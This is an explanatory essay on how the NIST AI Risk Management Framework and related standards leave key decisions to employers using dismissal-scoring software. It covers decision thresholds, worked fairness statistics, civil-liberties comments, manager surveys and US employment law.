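NIST has two unfinished projects that could help an employer choose defences. One is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a general guide to managing cybersecurity risk and is separate from the NIST AI RMF. The preliminary draft of the profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues), has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems (Secure), using AI for cyber defence (Defend), and thwarting attackers who use AI (Thwart).

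The Secure area is the most relevant to the dismissal program. The Thwart area matters to any company with a personnel database, even one that doesn't use AI, because an attacker could use AI to write a convincing email that tricks a manager into giving up a password.

NIST accepted comments on the draft until January 30, 2026, and held a workshop on it that month. NIST reports that the discussion covered governance, how attackers can reach AI systems, and how stable the profile would be over time. Detailed AI guidance is hard to keep stable, since a list of defences written for chatbots may need many changes once companies start using agents. The profile was still a draft in August 2026, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026).

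The other project concerns SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to a particular technology or situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. The overlays draw on the adversarial machine learning taxonomy and aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The predictive overlay would suit the original dismissal program, but once the vendor added the language model, the employer would also need to look at the generative overlay.

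NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay in January 2026. It asked for comments on the outline by February 13 to consider for the first public draft. The outline was still the most recent overlay text on the project's page on October 20, 2026, when NIST renamed the project to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

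SP 800-53 already contains controls for access and logging, so an employer can use those to deal with the supervisor who falsifies records without waiting for the overlays. The draft overlays would be more useful for attacks on the model itself, where a company's security staff may have less experience.

### A valid and secure score with a bad purpose

Suppose the vendor offers another score, predicting how many days of sick leave each employee will take next year. The vendor designed it to help employers choose whom to dismiss, and the company uses it for that. Validators find the design reasonable, because past illness often predicts future illness. The predictions prove accurate in every department. Security staff find that nobody has tampered with the records and that only authorised managers can see the scores.

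The program has passed every check, but the company is dismissing people because they are likely to be ill. Many people would find this indefensible however accurate the predictions were, and it could be illegal in many places.

In SR 26-2, the banking agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused". They say that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and they advise further analysis of the new use and a review of existing controls. This would help with a company that bought a score designed for planning staff cover and then used it for dismissals. It helps much less with the sick-leave score, because the company is using it exactly as the vendor intended. The agencies recommend starting development with a clear statement of purpose, but they offer no test of whether the purpose is acceptable.

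A validator could still object that the score might lead to lawsuits, fines or resignations, which count as model risk because they are financial consequences. But the strength of this objection depends on how likely the company is to have to pay. If few of the dismissed employees can afford a lawyer, the company's expected cost falls even though the employees are harmed just as much.

Security measures do not settle the matter either, because the company decides who is authorised to see what. If it lets managers see the predictions but not employees, good confidentiality controls will prevent an employee from finding out why the company chose them for dismissal. Good integrity controls will ensure that the manager sees the prediction the program actually made, but an employee should not lose a job over a prediction of illness even if the manager sees it unaltered.

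Someone on the validation or security team may well object anyway, and a validator with the standing described in SR 26-2 might persuade the company to stop. They would have to argue from the law, company policy or their own sense of fairness, since their test results would all be good. Making the program more accurate would not answer the objection, because it would only get better at picking out the people who are going to be ill.

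## What do the frameworks leave to whoever decides on a use?

The sick-leave score passed every check because none of them covered whether an employer should use it. NIST leaves that decision to the organisation. *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of NIST's framework, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST considers acceptable risk specific to each application and use, so an organisation should first look for limits in the law and in the rules of its sector or profession. If it finds none, it "should define reasonable risk tolerance" and then use the framework to manage its risks. NIST does not explain what makes a tolerance reasonable.

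Sector guidance may not supply specific criteria. The US banking agencies, for example, let each bank choose its own threshold for acting on poor model performance. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the criteria to the organisation.

Letting an organisation set its own risk tolerance makes sense when it is investing its own money. In the dismissal example, though, the company sets the tolerance but the employees bear most of the risk, which makes that risk easier for the company to accept.

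NIST also acknowledges that there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable", because people have not worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. It gives no examples, but dismissing employees seems a plausible one, since employers and employees are unlikely to agree on how many mistaken dismissals a more productive workforce is worth.

NIST also advises stopping when a risk is unacceptable, but it gives no general threshold, and its examples, such as severe harm that is already occurring, are hard to apply to dismissals. Wrongly losing a job is a severe harm to most people. If one wrongful dismissal is enough to require stopping, the employer could hardly use any program, because every program makes mistakes. Otherwise, the employer has to decide how many are enough.

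### Six open decisions

An organisation that has followed NIST's framework carefully still has to decide:

- whether to use AI at all
- how much error to tolerate
- which measure of fairness to apply
- how much weight to give the output
- what reasons to give the person affected
- who bears the remaining risk.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes everyone involved jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool", but it offers no test for either word. Some of those people may also have reasons to favor AI, since the vendor wants to sell the program and the personnel director may already have asked for the money. NIST's Playbook is firmer. Fergusson (2023) reads it as recommending a non-AI or non-technological solution wherever that would be more trustworthy, in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information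 Center (EPIC). For example, a company troubled by lateness might only need to start the morning shift after the first bus arrives.

NIST leaves the precise threshold values for error to "human judgment" and notes that some failures do more harm than others. The dismissal program can flag someone whose work is satisfactory or miss someone whose work is poor. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging someone usually reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second, so the company has to decide how to balance them.

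Fairness involves a similar choice. An employer might compare how often the program flags people in each group or how often it flags them wrongly, and the program could pass one comparison and fail the other. NIST notes that standards of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and that a system can be unfair even after its developers have reduced harmful bias. For example, its predictions may be balanced across groups, but people with disabilities may be unable to use it. NIST says that analysis can reveal a trade-off between such aims but cannot determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake.

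How much weight a manager gives the output matters as much as its accuracy. The manager could treat a flag as a reason to talk to the employee, as one factor among several, or as sufficient grounds for dismissal. If the flag is wrong, the employee has an uncomfortable conversation in the first case and loses their job in the last. Under subcategory MAP 2.2, NIST has the organisation document how people may use and oversee the output, but documenting any of these three uses would satisfy it.

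NIST suggests describing why a system made a particular prediction, mainly to help the people who operate, oversee or use the system. A dismissed employee may be none of these. Explaining a score is also different from justifying a dismissal. An employee who is told that the program scored them low for being late nine times in a year may also want to know why that is enough to lose a job, which the program's explanation does not cover. NIST adds that transparency measures should consider the need to protect proprietary information, which a vendor could cite as a reason to disclose less.

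NIST acknowledges that residual risk falls directly on end users or on the people and communities affected. It asks for this risk to be documented, but documentation does not change who bears the loss. If five people wrongly lose their jobs each year because of the program, the company could leave the loss with them, or take on some of it through generous severance pay, reinstatement or compensation. It could also seek a contract that makes the vendor pay, although few vendors are likely to sign one.

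### A rule for acting on a flag

A little arithmetic makes some of these decisions clearer. Suppose a program flags a case and an organisation must either act or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the flag is correct, W the loss from acting wrongly, and F the loss from wrongly failing to act. For simplicity, assume the right choice causes no loss.

If the organisation acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × F. Acting is better when (1 − p) × W is less than p × F. Dividing both sides by F and by 1 − p gives:

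W / F < p / (1 − p)

In words, acting lowers the expected loss only if the ratio of the two losses is below the odds that the flag is correct.

| Probability that the flag is correct | Acting lowers expected loss if a wrong action is |
|---|---|
| 50% | less bad than a wrong failure to act |
| 80% | less than 4 times as bad |
| 90% | less than 9 times as bad |
| 95% | less than 19 times as bad |
| 99% | less than 99 times as bad |

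Suppose a bank uses software to detect fraud. Blocking a genuine card payment costs $20 in annoyance and staff time, and letting a fraudulent one through costs $200. Blocking then makes sense whenever the probability of fraud is above about 9%, even if most of the blocked payments are genuine. Now suppose the bank wants to use the same flags to close accounts, and considers wrongly closing an account 20 times as bad as leaving a fraudster's account open. It would need flags that are correct more than 95% of the time, so flags that only just justify blocking a payment are far too unreliable for closing an account.

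The p in this rule is the share of *flags* that are correct. Vendors may instead advertise overall accuracy, which can be much higher. If only 1% of payments are fraudulent, a program could be right about 98% of all payments and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

An organisation can estimate p by testing if it can find out which flags were correct, but no test can produce the loss ratio. Research can inform the ratio, for example by showing how long dismissed employees stay out of work and how much less they earn afterwards. But somebody still has to decide how many poor performers the company should keep to avoid one wrongful dismissal. That decision also depends on whose losses count. A company that counts only its own will set W low, because the employee bears most of the loss from a wrongful dismissal, and the rule will then justify dismissal on quite weak evidence.

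NIST's framework calls for organisations to measure errors and examine their consequences. Fergusson notes that the Playbook also suggests regularly evaluating the consequences of failures to inform go/no-go decisions. NIST does not say how to weigh one consequence against another.

The rule also works in reverse, because a decision implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If a company dismisses people on flags that are correct 80% of the time and believes it is reducing expected loss, it must consider a wrongful dismissal less than four times as bad as keeping a poor performer, even if its managers would never write that down.

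An employer usually has options besides dismissing someone and doing nothing. Asking the employee about the flag takes little effort and may reveal that the flag is wrong, so it will often be better than either.

### Are people owed individual reasons?

Some people would reject the rule for dismissals even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose 100 people work a night shift in a warehouse. Camera footage shows 95 of them stealing stock while the other five refuse to join in, but they all wear identical overalls and masks, so nobody can tell who is who. Each employee has a 95% probability of being a thief. If the company considers a wrongful dismissal ten times as bad as keeping a thief, the rule favours dismissing all 100.

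Many people would say it is wrong for the company to do this, because it has no evidence about any one employee except that they were on the shift. The dismissal program is less extreme, since it uses each employee's own attendance and output, but its prediction still depends on how other people with similar records went on to perform. An employee can reasonably object that those people's failures are not a reason to dismiss someone else.

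A defender of the rule could include in the calculation the harm of dismissing someone without individual reasons, R, which occurs whether or not the flag is correct. Acting then lowers the expected loss only if (1 − p) × W + R is less than p × F. If R is at least as large as F, no flag is accurate enough to meet this condition, and the defender reaches the same conclusion as the critic.

People who regard reasons as a right would refuse to trade them for other benefits. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not justify handing authority to a system. It proposes first excluding any use that violates minimum rights, then comparing the remaining options on performance and other criteria. This approach fits the warehouse case better than the simple rule does. However, the proposal is conceptual and has not been trialled,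 and organisations that disagree about which rights are minimal will exclude different uses.

The objection also applies to people. A manager who dismisses an employee for being "the type who never improves" is also generalising from earlier employees, probably far fewer than the program used. If employees have a right to reasons based on their individual case, removing the software does not satisfy that right.

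### What civil liberties groups asked NIST to add

NIST published the second draft of its framework in August 2022. More than 70 organisations and individuals responded, according to NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. They included Microsoft, Google, the US Chamber of Commerce and Workday, which sells personnel software. Civil liberties groups also responded, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and EPIC.

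The ACLU's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI systems at all. The ACLU thought parts of the draft made abandoning a system sound drastic, when it can be routine. In its example, a government might spend millions building a system to detect fraudulent benefit claims, millions more auditing it, and millions more compensating people wrongly refused benefits. Having no system could be cheaper, even if the government paid out more in benefits.

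The ACLU wanted organisations to record, throughout a system's life, the alternatives they had considered, including those without AI. It also wanted them to publish the conditions under which they would withdraw the system and the "bright lines" they would not cross even if the law allowed it. It wanted people affected by a system to be able to correct false information and contest decisions, because an explanation alone gives them no way to change the outcome.

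EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) focused on accountability. It noted that a company could ignore NIST's guidance, or falsely claim to follow it, without consequences. EPIC asked NIST to include enforcement actions, penalties or other ways of holding companies to account. It also wanted NIST to give more specific examples and to explicitly denounce emotion recognition and systems that infer people's traits from their bodies or faces. EPIC accepted that NIST should remain flexible, and it strongly supported the advice to stop when risks are high and harm is imminent.

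NIST made several changes between the second draft and the final text of January 2023 that bear on these requests.

| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AI | "Viable alternative systems" | "Viable non-AI alternative systems" |
| Withdrawing a system | Part of monitoring after deployment | Also a subcategory of its own, GOVERN 1.7 |
| Appeals | Part of monitoring after deployment | Also part of MEASURE 3.3, on feedback from users and communities |
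| When to stop | In "some cases" of the "highest risk" | In cases of "unacceptable" risk |
| Uses to avoid | None named | None named |
| Penalties | None | None |

NIST had so many commenters that it is hard to know who was responsible for any one change. It clearly moved towards the ACLU's position on alternatives, withdrawal and appeals, but it did not supply the criteria for deciding against a system.

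But NIST weakened other parts of the draft. The ACLU had wanted affected communities to help make decisions, not just be consulted. The draft had assessors consult these communities without conditions. In the final text, they do so "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk can consult less. NIST also removed a subcategory on assessing benefits against impacts, although the framework's first part still bases the decision to deploy on risks, costs and benefits.

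The draft described the framework as equipping organisations to define a reasonable risk tolerance. The final text more modestly, and probably more accurately, describes it as helping organisations manage risks after they have defined their tolerance.

### The case for flexibility

Defenders of NIST's approach argue that one threshold cannot fit every use, and the decision rule supports them. In the fraud example, the same bank needed flags to be correct 9% of the time for one use and 95% for another, so any single threshold would have been badly wrong for at least one.

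NIST could still have asked each organisation to choose a figure and justify it in public. According to Fergusson, the Playbook suggests that an organisation identify a maximum risk tolerance above which it will not deploy a system. However, the organisation does not have to publish this maximum and can raise it if test results are disappointing. Avanade, a technology consultancy that commented on NIST's draft, asked for simple guidance on how to establish a tolerance. Such guidance would have helped without imposing the same limit on everyone.

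Another argument is that flexibility encourages adoption. NIST intended its draft to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, described the framework as pro-innovation and accessible to a broad audience. More companies will plausibly adopt voluntary guidance if it doesn't tell them to give up a product. But adoption is only useful if it changes what companies do, and a company that adopts the framework with a very high risk tolerance may change little. Its customers cannot easily tell it apart from a stricter company.

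Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, agree that standards leave out scoring methods to give organisations flexibility, but they consider the omission a weakness. They complain that organisations have no common way to tell whether a chatbot that makes things up is riskier than a recommendation program whose accuracy is slipping. They propose a composite risk score, which could help a company decide which system to fix first. The company would still have to choose the score at which to stop using a system.

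A further defence is that legislatures should set the limits on how companies may treat people. Legislators answer to voters and can attach penalties to their rules, which NIST cannot do. This is a good answer to EPIC's request for penalties. It is less convincing on emotion recognition, because EPIC objected partly that the technology does not work. EPIC argued that it relies on a clear link between facial expressions and emotions that researchers have repeatedly disproved. As a measurement agency, NIST is well placed to judge whether a product measures what its seller claims.

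Leaving limits to legislatures also does little for people in places where legislators have not set any. The employer then decides, and the ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect a voluntary framework to make companies turn down profit from a tool they had already invested in. NIST concedes part of this, saying that using its framework will not by itself provide the appropriate incentives. EPIC suggested that more specific guidance from NIST could also give regulators and legislators something to build on, so NIST could help them and still leave them the final decision.

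In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) goes further than either group and argues that a public or other recognised authority should license each deployment. Saparning points out that an organisation can comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a border post. Saparning writes that the framework "stops short of authorisation", and contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify aircraft as airworthy.

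That is a fair description of NIST's framework, but the comparison with aircraft is limited because almost everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, while people disagree about what counts as a good reason to dismiss someone. Under Saparning's proposal, each jurisdiction would set its own thresholds for each field. An official would then have to decide how many wrongful dismissals are too many, a judgement that NIST now leaves to the employer.

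## How would an employer apply NIST's framework to dismissals?

Some employers already use software to help decide whom to discipline or dismiss, so they are making this judgement whether or not they quantify it. Nobody knows how many employers use software this way, partly because most of the surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

### How common is AI in dismissals?

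The best survey is probably the one reported in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with no product to promote. It covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Across the six countries, 14% of firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance, and 23% had tools for rewarding good performance. Adoption of tools for evaluating workers varied widely, from around 90% in the United States to 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan.

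The OECD counted any software that automates or supports a manager's task, even if it contains no AI. It also didn't ask about dismissal separately from other sanctions, such as a written warning or a smaller bonus.

Surveys that ask about dismissal give much higher figures. In July 2026, ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 US managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff. In *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), the company reports that 59% of them used AI to help decide lay-offs, which usually remove a job, and 58% used it to help decide firings, which remove a particular person for poor work or misconduct. The company sells résumé templates, so it has an interest in people worrying about their jobs. The trade publication HR Dive described the respondents simply as managers who use AI at work, which makes the practice sound more common than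 the survey can show.

A 2025 survey by Resume Builder, another résumé company, had a broader sample of 1,342 US managers. According to *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, six in ten relied on AI for decisions about their staff, and 64% of those, or a little under four in ten of all the managers surveyed, used it for terminations. These figures could cover very different uses, from a manager once asking a chatbot to compare two performance reviews to a company scoring its whole workforce.

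In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, 80% of managers who used AI for lay-offs had it consider performance and productivity, 57% attendance, and 31% frequent sick days or medical leave, so the sick-leave score described earlier is plausible. Of all the managers surveyed, 43% at least occasionally let AI make a lay-off decision unsupervised, and 58% could not confirm that their company had tested the AI for bias.

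Littler, a law firm that can expect more work if employers worry about AI, surveyed more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and personnel staff. In its *Annual Employer Survey Report* (2026), 54% said their organisation used AI in human resources, but only 41% said it limited AI's use for certain functions or decisions. MyPerfectResume, another résumé service, surveyed 1,000 hiring managers, and only 51% were confident that employers use AI fairly in lay-offs, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*.

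### Govern: an invented employer

An invented employer with 10,000 staff is thinking of buying a dismissal program like the one described earlier, with scores based on attendance, output and customer ratings. All the numbers in this case are also invented and describe no real product.

Under the govern function, the employer makes its chief operating officer accountable for the program rather than the personnel director, who has already argued for buying it. The employer adds the program to its inventory of AI systems and finds that two departments are already using a trial version for coaching. NIST also calls for policies on the risks of software from other companies, so the employer's draft contract requires the vendor to disclose its test results and allow independent testing.

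The directors then discuss how bad a wrongful dismissal is compared with keeping someone whose work is below standard. The finance director considers them equally bad, since either way the company ends up with the wrong person in a job. The personnel director considers a wrongful dismissal ten times as bad, because the employee may lose their home. Nothing in NIST's framework shows which of them is right.

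An employer would do better to choose the ratio before anyone tests the program. After seeing the results, they may be tempted to choose one the program already satisfies.

The employer could get the outside feedback that NIST recommends by inviting comments from staff, or by giving elected staff representatives a vote on whether to buy the program. A vote would give staff much more power, and the employer decides which to offer.

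### Map: can anyone measure "below standard"?

In the map function, the employer writes down that the program's purpose is to find staff whose work is below standard. It then has to define "below standard". NIST includes "construct validation" among the matters to document under MAP 2.3. A construct is something people cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or job performance, and validating it means checking that a measurement captures it and not something else.

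Each of the program's three inputs could easily reflect something other than the employee's performance. A warehouse worker's output depends partly on the age of the forklift. Attendance falls when an employee has a sick child. Customer ratings can reflect long queues or customers' prejudice. NIST warns that metrics can inadvertently reflect unrelated factors, and that people can game them. For example, staff who know the program counts completed jobs may leave difficult ones to colleagues.

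The vendor had to teach the program which combinations of these inputs indicate poor work. Suppose it used past employees' records, with each employee's rating from their manager as the "label", the answer that the program learns to predict. The program then predicts how managers would rate an employee, so its predictions are only as good as the managers' judgement. If managers tended to mark down people who worked from home, the program will probably do the same.

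Testing will not expose this problem if the testers also use managers' ratings. The program would look accurate because it agrees with the managers, even where they are wrong. Records of past dismissals make poor labels for a similar reason, since they show whom managers chose to dismiss, whether or not those employees deserved it.

Even quite good managers would produce unreliable ratings. Suppose 400 of the employer's 10,000 staff are below standard, and managers recognise 90% of them but wrongly mark down 3% of everyone else. They would give poor ratings to 360 people who deserve them and 288 who don't, so 44% of the poor ratings would be wrong. Anyone who tested the program against these ratings would wrongly count the 288 as poor performers.

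In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a dispute over measurement. The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs and fired those who tested positive unless they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine about 1.3% of the time, and white ones just under 0.3%. The plaintiffs denied using cocaine. Their experts argued that residue in the air binds more readily to hair with more melanin, so the test could flag people who had never taken the drug. The department's experts disputed this and pointed to studies in which urine and blood tests showed similar racial differences.

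The two sides in the First Circuit case disagreed about the chemistry, and the court did not decide who was right. But they agreed on what the test was supposed to detect and could compare it with other tests for the same thing. An employer that wants to detect work "below standard" has no other test to compare its program with.

The employer could build a rough equivalent by having two trained assessors, neither of whom has seen the program's scores, independently examine the work of the same few hundred employees against a written standard. If the assessors usually agree, the employer can test the program against their judgments. If they often disagree about who is below standard, the employer cannot meaningfully say that the program is 80% or 90% accurate at finding those employees, and it should probably stop there.

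This is more likely to work for some jobs than for others. Assessors can count a technician's missed safety checks, but they may never agree on whether a nurse is kind enough to patients. If anyone can count what the standard measures, though, the employer may not need AI to find who falls short. Someone also still has to decide how many missed checks are too many.

Suppose the assessors agree and the employer decides to go ahead with testing. Following the map function, the employer has asked what it is measuring and recorded the answer. But the employer itself chose the standard and decided that attendance and customer ratings are acceptable evidence in a dismissal.

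### Measure: how often is a flag correct?

The assessors' work suggests that 400 of the 10,000 staff (4%) are below standard. The program correctly flags 320 of them (80%) and wrongly flags 480 of the other 9,600 (5%).

| | Below standard | Satisfactory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 800 flags, 320 (40%) are correct. The program wrongly flags only 5% of satisfactory employees, but they outnumber poor ones 24 to 1, so most of the flags are wrong.

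The vendor could truthfully advertise that the program classifies 94.4% of employees correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would do better, at 96%.

The vendor might also have results from another customer where 20% of the staff were below standard. If the program still flagged 80% of below-standard staff and 5% of the others, it would make 1,600 correct flags and 400 wrong ones for every 10,000 staff, so 80% of its flags there would be correct. The employer therefore has good reason to test the program on its own staff and, as NIST advises, to document how far results from elsewhere apply.

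NIST also wants performance assessments to include measures of uncertainty. In a random sample of 500 employees, only about 20 would be below standard. If the program caught 16 of them, the employer would estimate that it catches 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be under 60% or over 90%. To narrow that range, the assessors would need to examine far more people, or concentrate on likely poor performers and adjust the estimate to account for that.

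Under the earlier decision rule, acting on a flag lowers the expected loss only if W / F is less than p / (1 − p). Here p is 0.4, so W / F must be less than 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. Dismissing everyone the program flags therefore makes sense only if a wrongful dismissal is less than two-thirds as bad as keeping an underperformer. The finance director considers them equally bad, so both the finance director and the personnel director should reject this policy.

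The personnel director would be satisfied only if more than 91% of flags were correct. If the program still caught 320 poor performers, it could wrongly flag no more than 31 satisfactory employees, or about 0.3% of them, compared with 5% now. A little more tuning seems unlikely to reduce the errors that much.

A flag is still informative. A randomly chosen employee has a 4% chance of being below standard, and a flag raises that to 40%. That is easily enough to justify a conversation or a closer look at the employee's work.

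### Measure: is the program fair?

Now suppose that 7,000 of the staff belong to group A and 3,000 to group B, which could be two ethnic groups. The program flags 490 people in group A and 310 in group B.

Employers and software developers often use the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb rather than a legal definition of discrimination. Under the rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In hiring, "selection" means getting the job, but in dismissals it could mean either keeping the job or losing it, and the employer can get opposite results depending on which meaning it chooses.

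| Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | At least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, if the employer dismisses everyone flagged | 93.0% | 89.7% | 0.96 | Yes |
| Flagged for dismissal | 7.0% | 10.3% | 0.68 | No |

The First Circuit noticed the same problem in the Boston case. It imagined a police department with 500 black and 1,200 white officers that fires 90 black officers and no white ones. The department retains 82% of its black officers and all of its white ones, so it passes a test based on retention. A test based on firing is too strict, because the department would fail it after firing a single black officer and nobody else.

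In the actual case, the lower court insisted on using passing rates and ruled for the police department. The judge thought that looking at failure rates missed the point of the rule, according to Califano and Kappelman (2012). The First Circuit refused to treat the rule as decisive either way.

A test of retention rates is particularly weak when dismissals are rare. An employer that dismissed nobody in group A could dismiss a fifth of group B and still pass.

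The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for the number of people involved. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten of each. Both firms fail the rule, but if the smaller one had hired one more woman and one fewer man, men would have been the group with the lower hiring rate.

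A significance test deals with this. The program flags 8% of all staff, so if it flagged both groups at that rate, it would flag about 240 people in group B instead of 310. Chance alone would produce some difference. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is about 0.59 percentage points here. The observed difference is 3.33 points, so:

z = 3.33 / 0.59 ≈ 5.6

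Statisticians usually call a difference significant when z is above 1.96. If the program treated the two groups alike, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. With the same percentages but only 100 staff, z would be about 0.6, and the employer would have no good evidence of a real difference.

### Why the flag rates do not settle it

A significant difference does not show what caused it, because two different situations could produce the same flags. In both situations below, the program flags 80% of the poor performers in each group.

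| | If the program's error rates are equal | If equal shares are below standard |
|---|---|---|
| Below standard, group A | 187 people (2.7%) | 280 people (4.0%) |
| Below standard, group B | 213 people (7.1%) | 120 people (4.0%) |
| Satisfactory staff wrongly flagged, group A | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Satisfactory staff wrongly flagged, group B | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Flags that are correct, group A | 30% | 46% |
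| Flags that are correct, group B | 55% | 31% |

If the error rates are equal, the program flags more of group B because more of its employees are below standard, and a satisfactory employee is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. If equal shares of each group are below standard, a satisfactory employee in group B is nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A.

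To find out which is true, the employer needs to know who is really below standard in each group, which is again the problem of measurement. Suppose the true share is 4% in both groups, but the assessors overlook 93 poor performers in group A and wrongly mark down 93 satisfactory employees in group B. The records would then show 187 people below standard in group A and 213 in group B. A program that reproduced the assessors' bias could appear to have equal error rates, and the employer might conclude that it was fair.

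Even if the assessments are perfect and the error rates really are equal, a flag is correct 55% of the time for group B but only 30% for group A. An employer that dismissed everyone flagged would therefore be wrong far more often about those from group A. The vendor could adjust the program so that flags were correct 40% of the time in both groups while still catching 80% of the poor performers in each. But the program would then wrongly flag 3.3% of satisfactory staff in group A and 9.2% in group B.

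No amount of adjustment can avoid this trade-off. Let b be the share of a group that is below standard, c the share of those people the program catches, and p, as before, the probability that a flag is correct. Then:

share of satisfactory staff wrongly flagged = c × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

If c and p are the same for both groups but b is not, the share wrongly flagged must differ between them, unless every flag is correct. Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows this. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a similar result for risk scores. It requires that a given score mean the same probability in every group, and that people with the same true outcome get the same average score whichever group they belong to. When the groups' true rates differ and prediction is imperfect, common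 measures of fairness cannot all hold at once.

This is a good reason for NIST not to choose one measure for everybody. The best comparison depends on what happens to the people concerned. If a flag leads to free training, the employer might worry most about overlooking people who need it. If it leads to dismissal, the share of satisfactory staff wrongly flagged seems more important, because they lose their jobs for no good reason.

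However, that measure is only as reliable as the assessments. Flag rates are cruder, but biased assessors cannot distort them, because the employer can calculate them without deciding who is a good employee. An employer with any doubts about its assessments should look at both. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm testing a model before use has information it would not have afterwards. They recommend combining several measures instead of designing a model to pass one comparison of selection rates.

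The framework is flexible enough that the employer could calculate and document every ratio, then tell its staff only that the program scored 0.96 on a well-known fairness test. MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory on fairness, would not prevent this.

### Manage: what the employer does with 800 flags

Under MANAGE 1.1, the employer decides whether the program achieves its purpose and whether to proceed. The purpose the employer wrote down was to find staff whose work is below standard. The program finds 320 of the 400 such staff, but it also picks out 480 people whose work is satisfactory. Whether it achieves its purpose depends on how much weight the employer gives to these mistakes.

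Both directors rule out dismissing everyone flagged. They consider using the flags only to choose whose work to examine more closely. Suppose new assessors, who do not see the scores, confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. They would confirm 288 poor performers and 24 satisfactory employees. About 92% of the confirmed cases would be correct, which just meets the personnel director's requirement.

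The 92% figure holds only if the assessors make different mistakes from the program. If they rely on the same customer ratings, a cashier with long queues may fail both times, and the true figure will be much lower. Only evidence from real reviews can show how much reviewers improve on a program's output.

As NIST recommends, the employer also compares this plan with not using the program, in which case supervisors could refer people for the same assessment. The employer would need to know how often supervisors' referrals are correct. If 20% are correct, the program is a clear improvement on current practice, even though most of its own flags are wrong. If 60% are correct, the program's main advantage would be finding people whom supervisors miss.

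If the employer goes ahead, it monitors the share of flags that the assessors confirm in each group. It also has to decide what result would make it switch the program off. For example, it could write down that it will suspend the program if the assessors confirm fewer than a third of the flags in any quarter.

The employer will still have wrongly dismissed 24 of the 312 people, and will not know which ones. Appeals may identify some of them, and under NIST's framework those people should at least hear about the mistake. The employer decides whether to also give them their jobs back or back pay, unless a contract or the law requires it.

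## What does the law add when software helps decide who is hired or dismissed?

In most of the United States, the invented employer could lawfully dismiss the 24 satisfactory employees whom its assessors misjudged, and could refuse to take them back after discovering the mistake. American employment is usually "at will", so either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or a contract forbids it. In most of Europe, including Germany, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss anyone, and a flag may fall far short of that.

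### Forbidden reasons in US law

Some Americans have more protection. Montana requires good cause for dismissal once an employee has finished a probationary period, union contracts usually require "just cause", and New York City gives fast-food workers similar protection. Everyone else relies mainly on statutes that forbid dismissal for particular reasons. The best known is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover disability and, for people 40 and older, age.

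A lawyer would have good grounds for objecting to the sick-leave score described earlier under two of these statutes. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year, and employers may not count that leave against them. A score that predicts future absence from past absence does count it against them, unless the vendor removes protected leave from the data. The score also raises a problem under the Americans with Disabilities Act, because people with disabilities are likely to be over-represented among those it flags.

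The other program scores attendance, output and customer ratings, none of which is an obviously forbidden reason. It is legally vulnerable because it flags 10.3% of group B and only 7.0% of group A.

### Disparate impact

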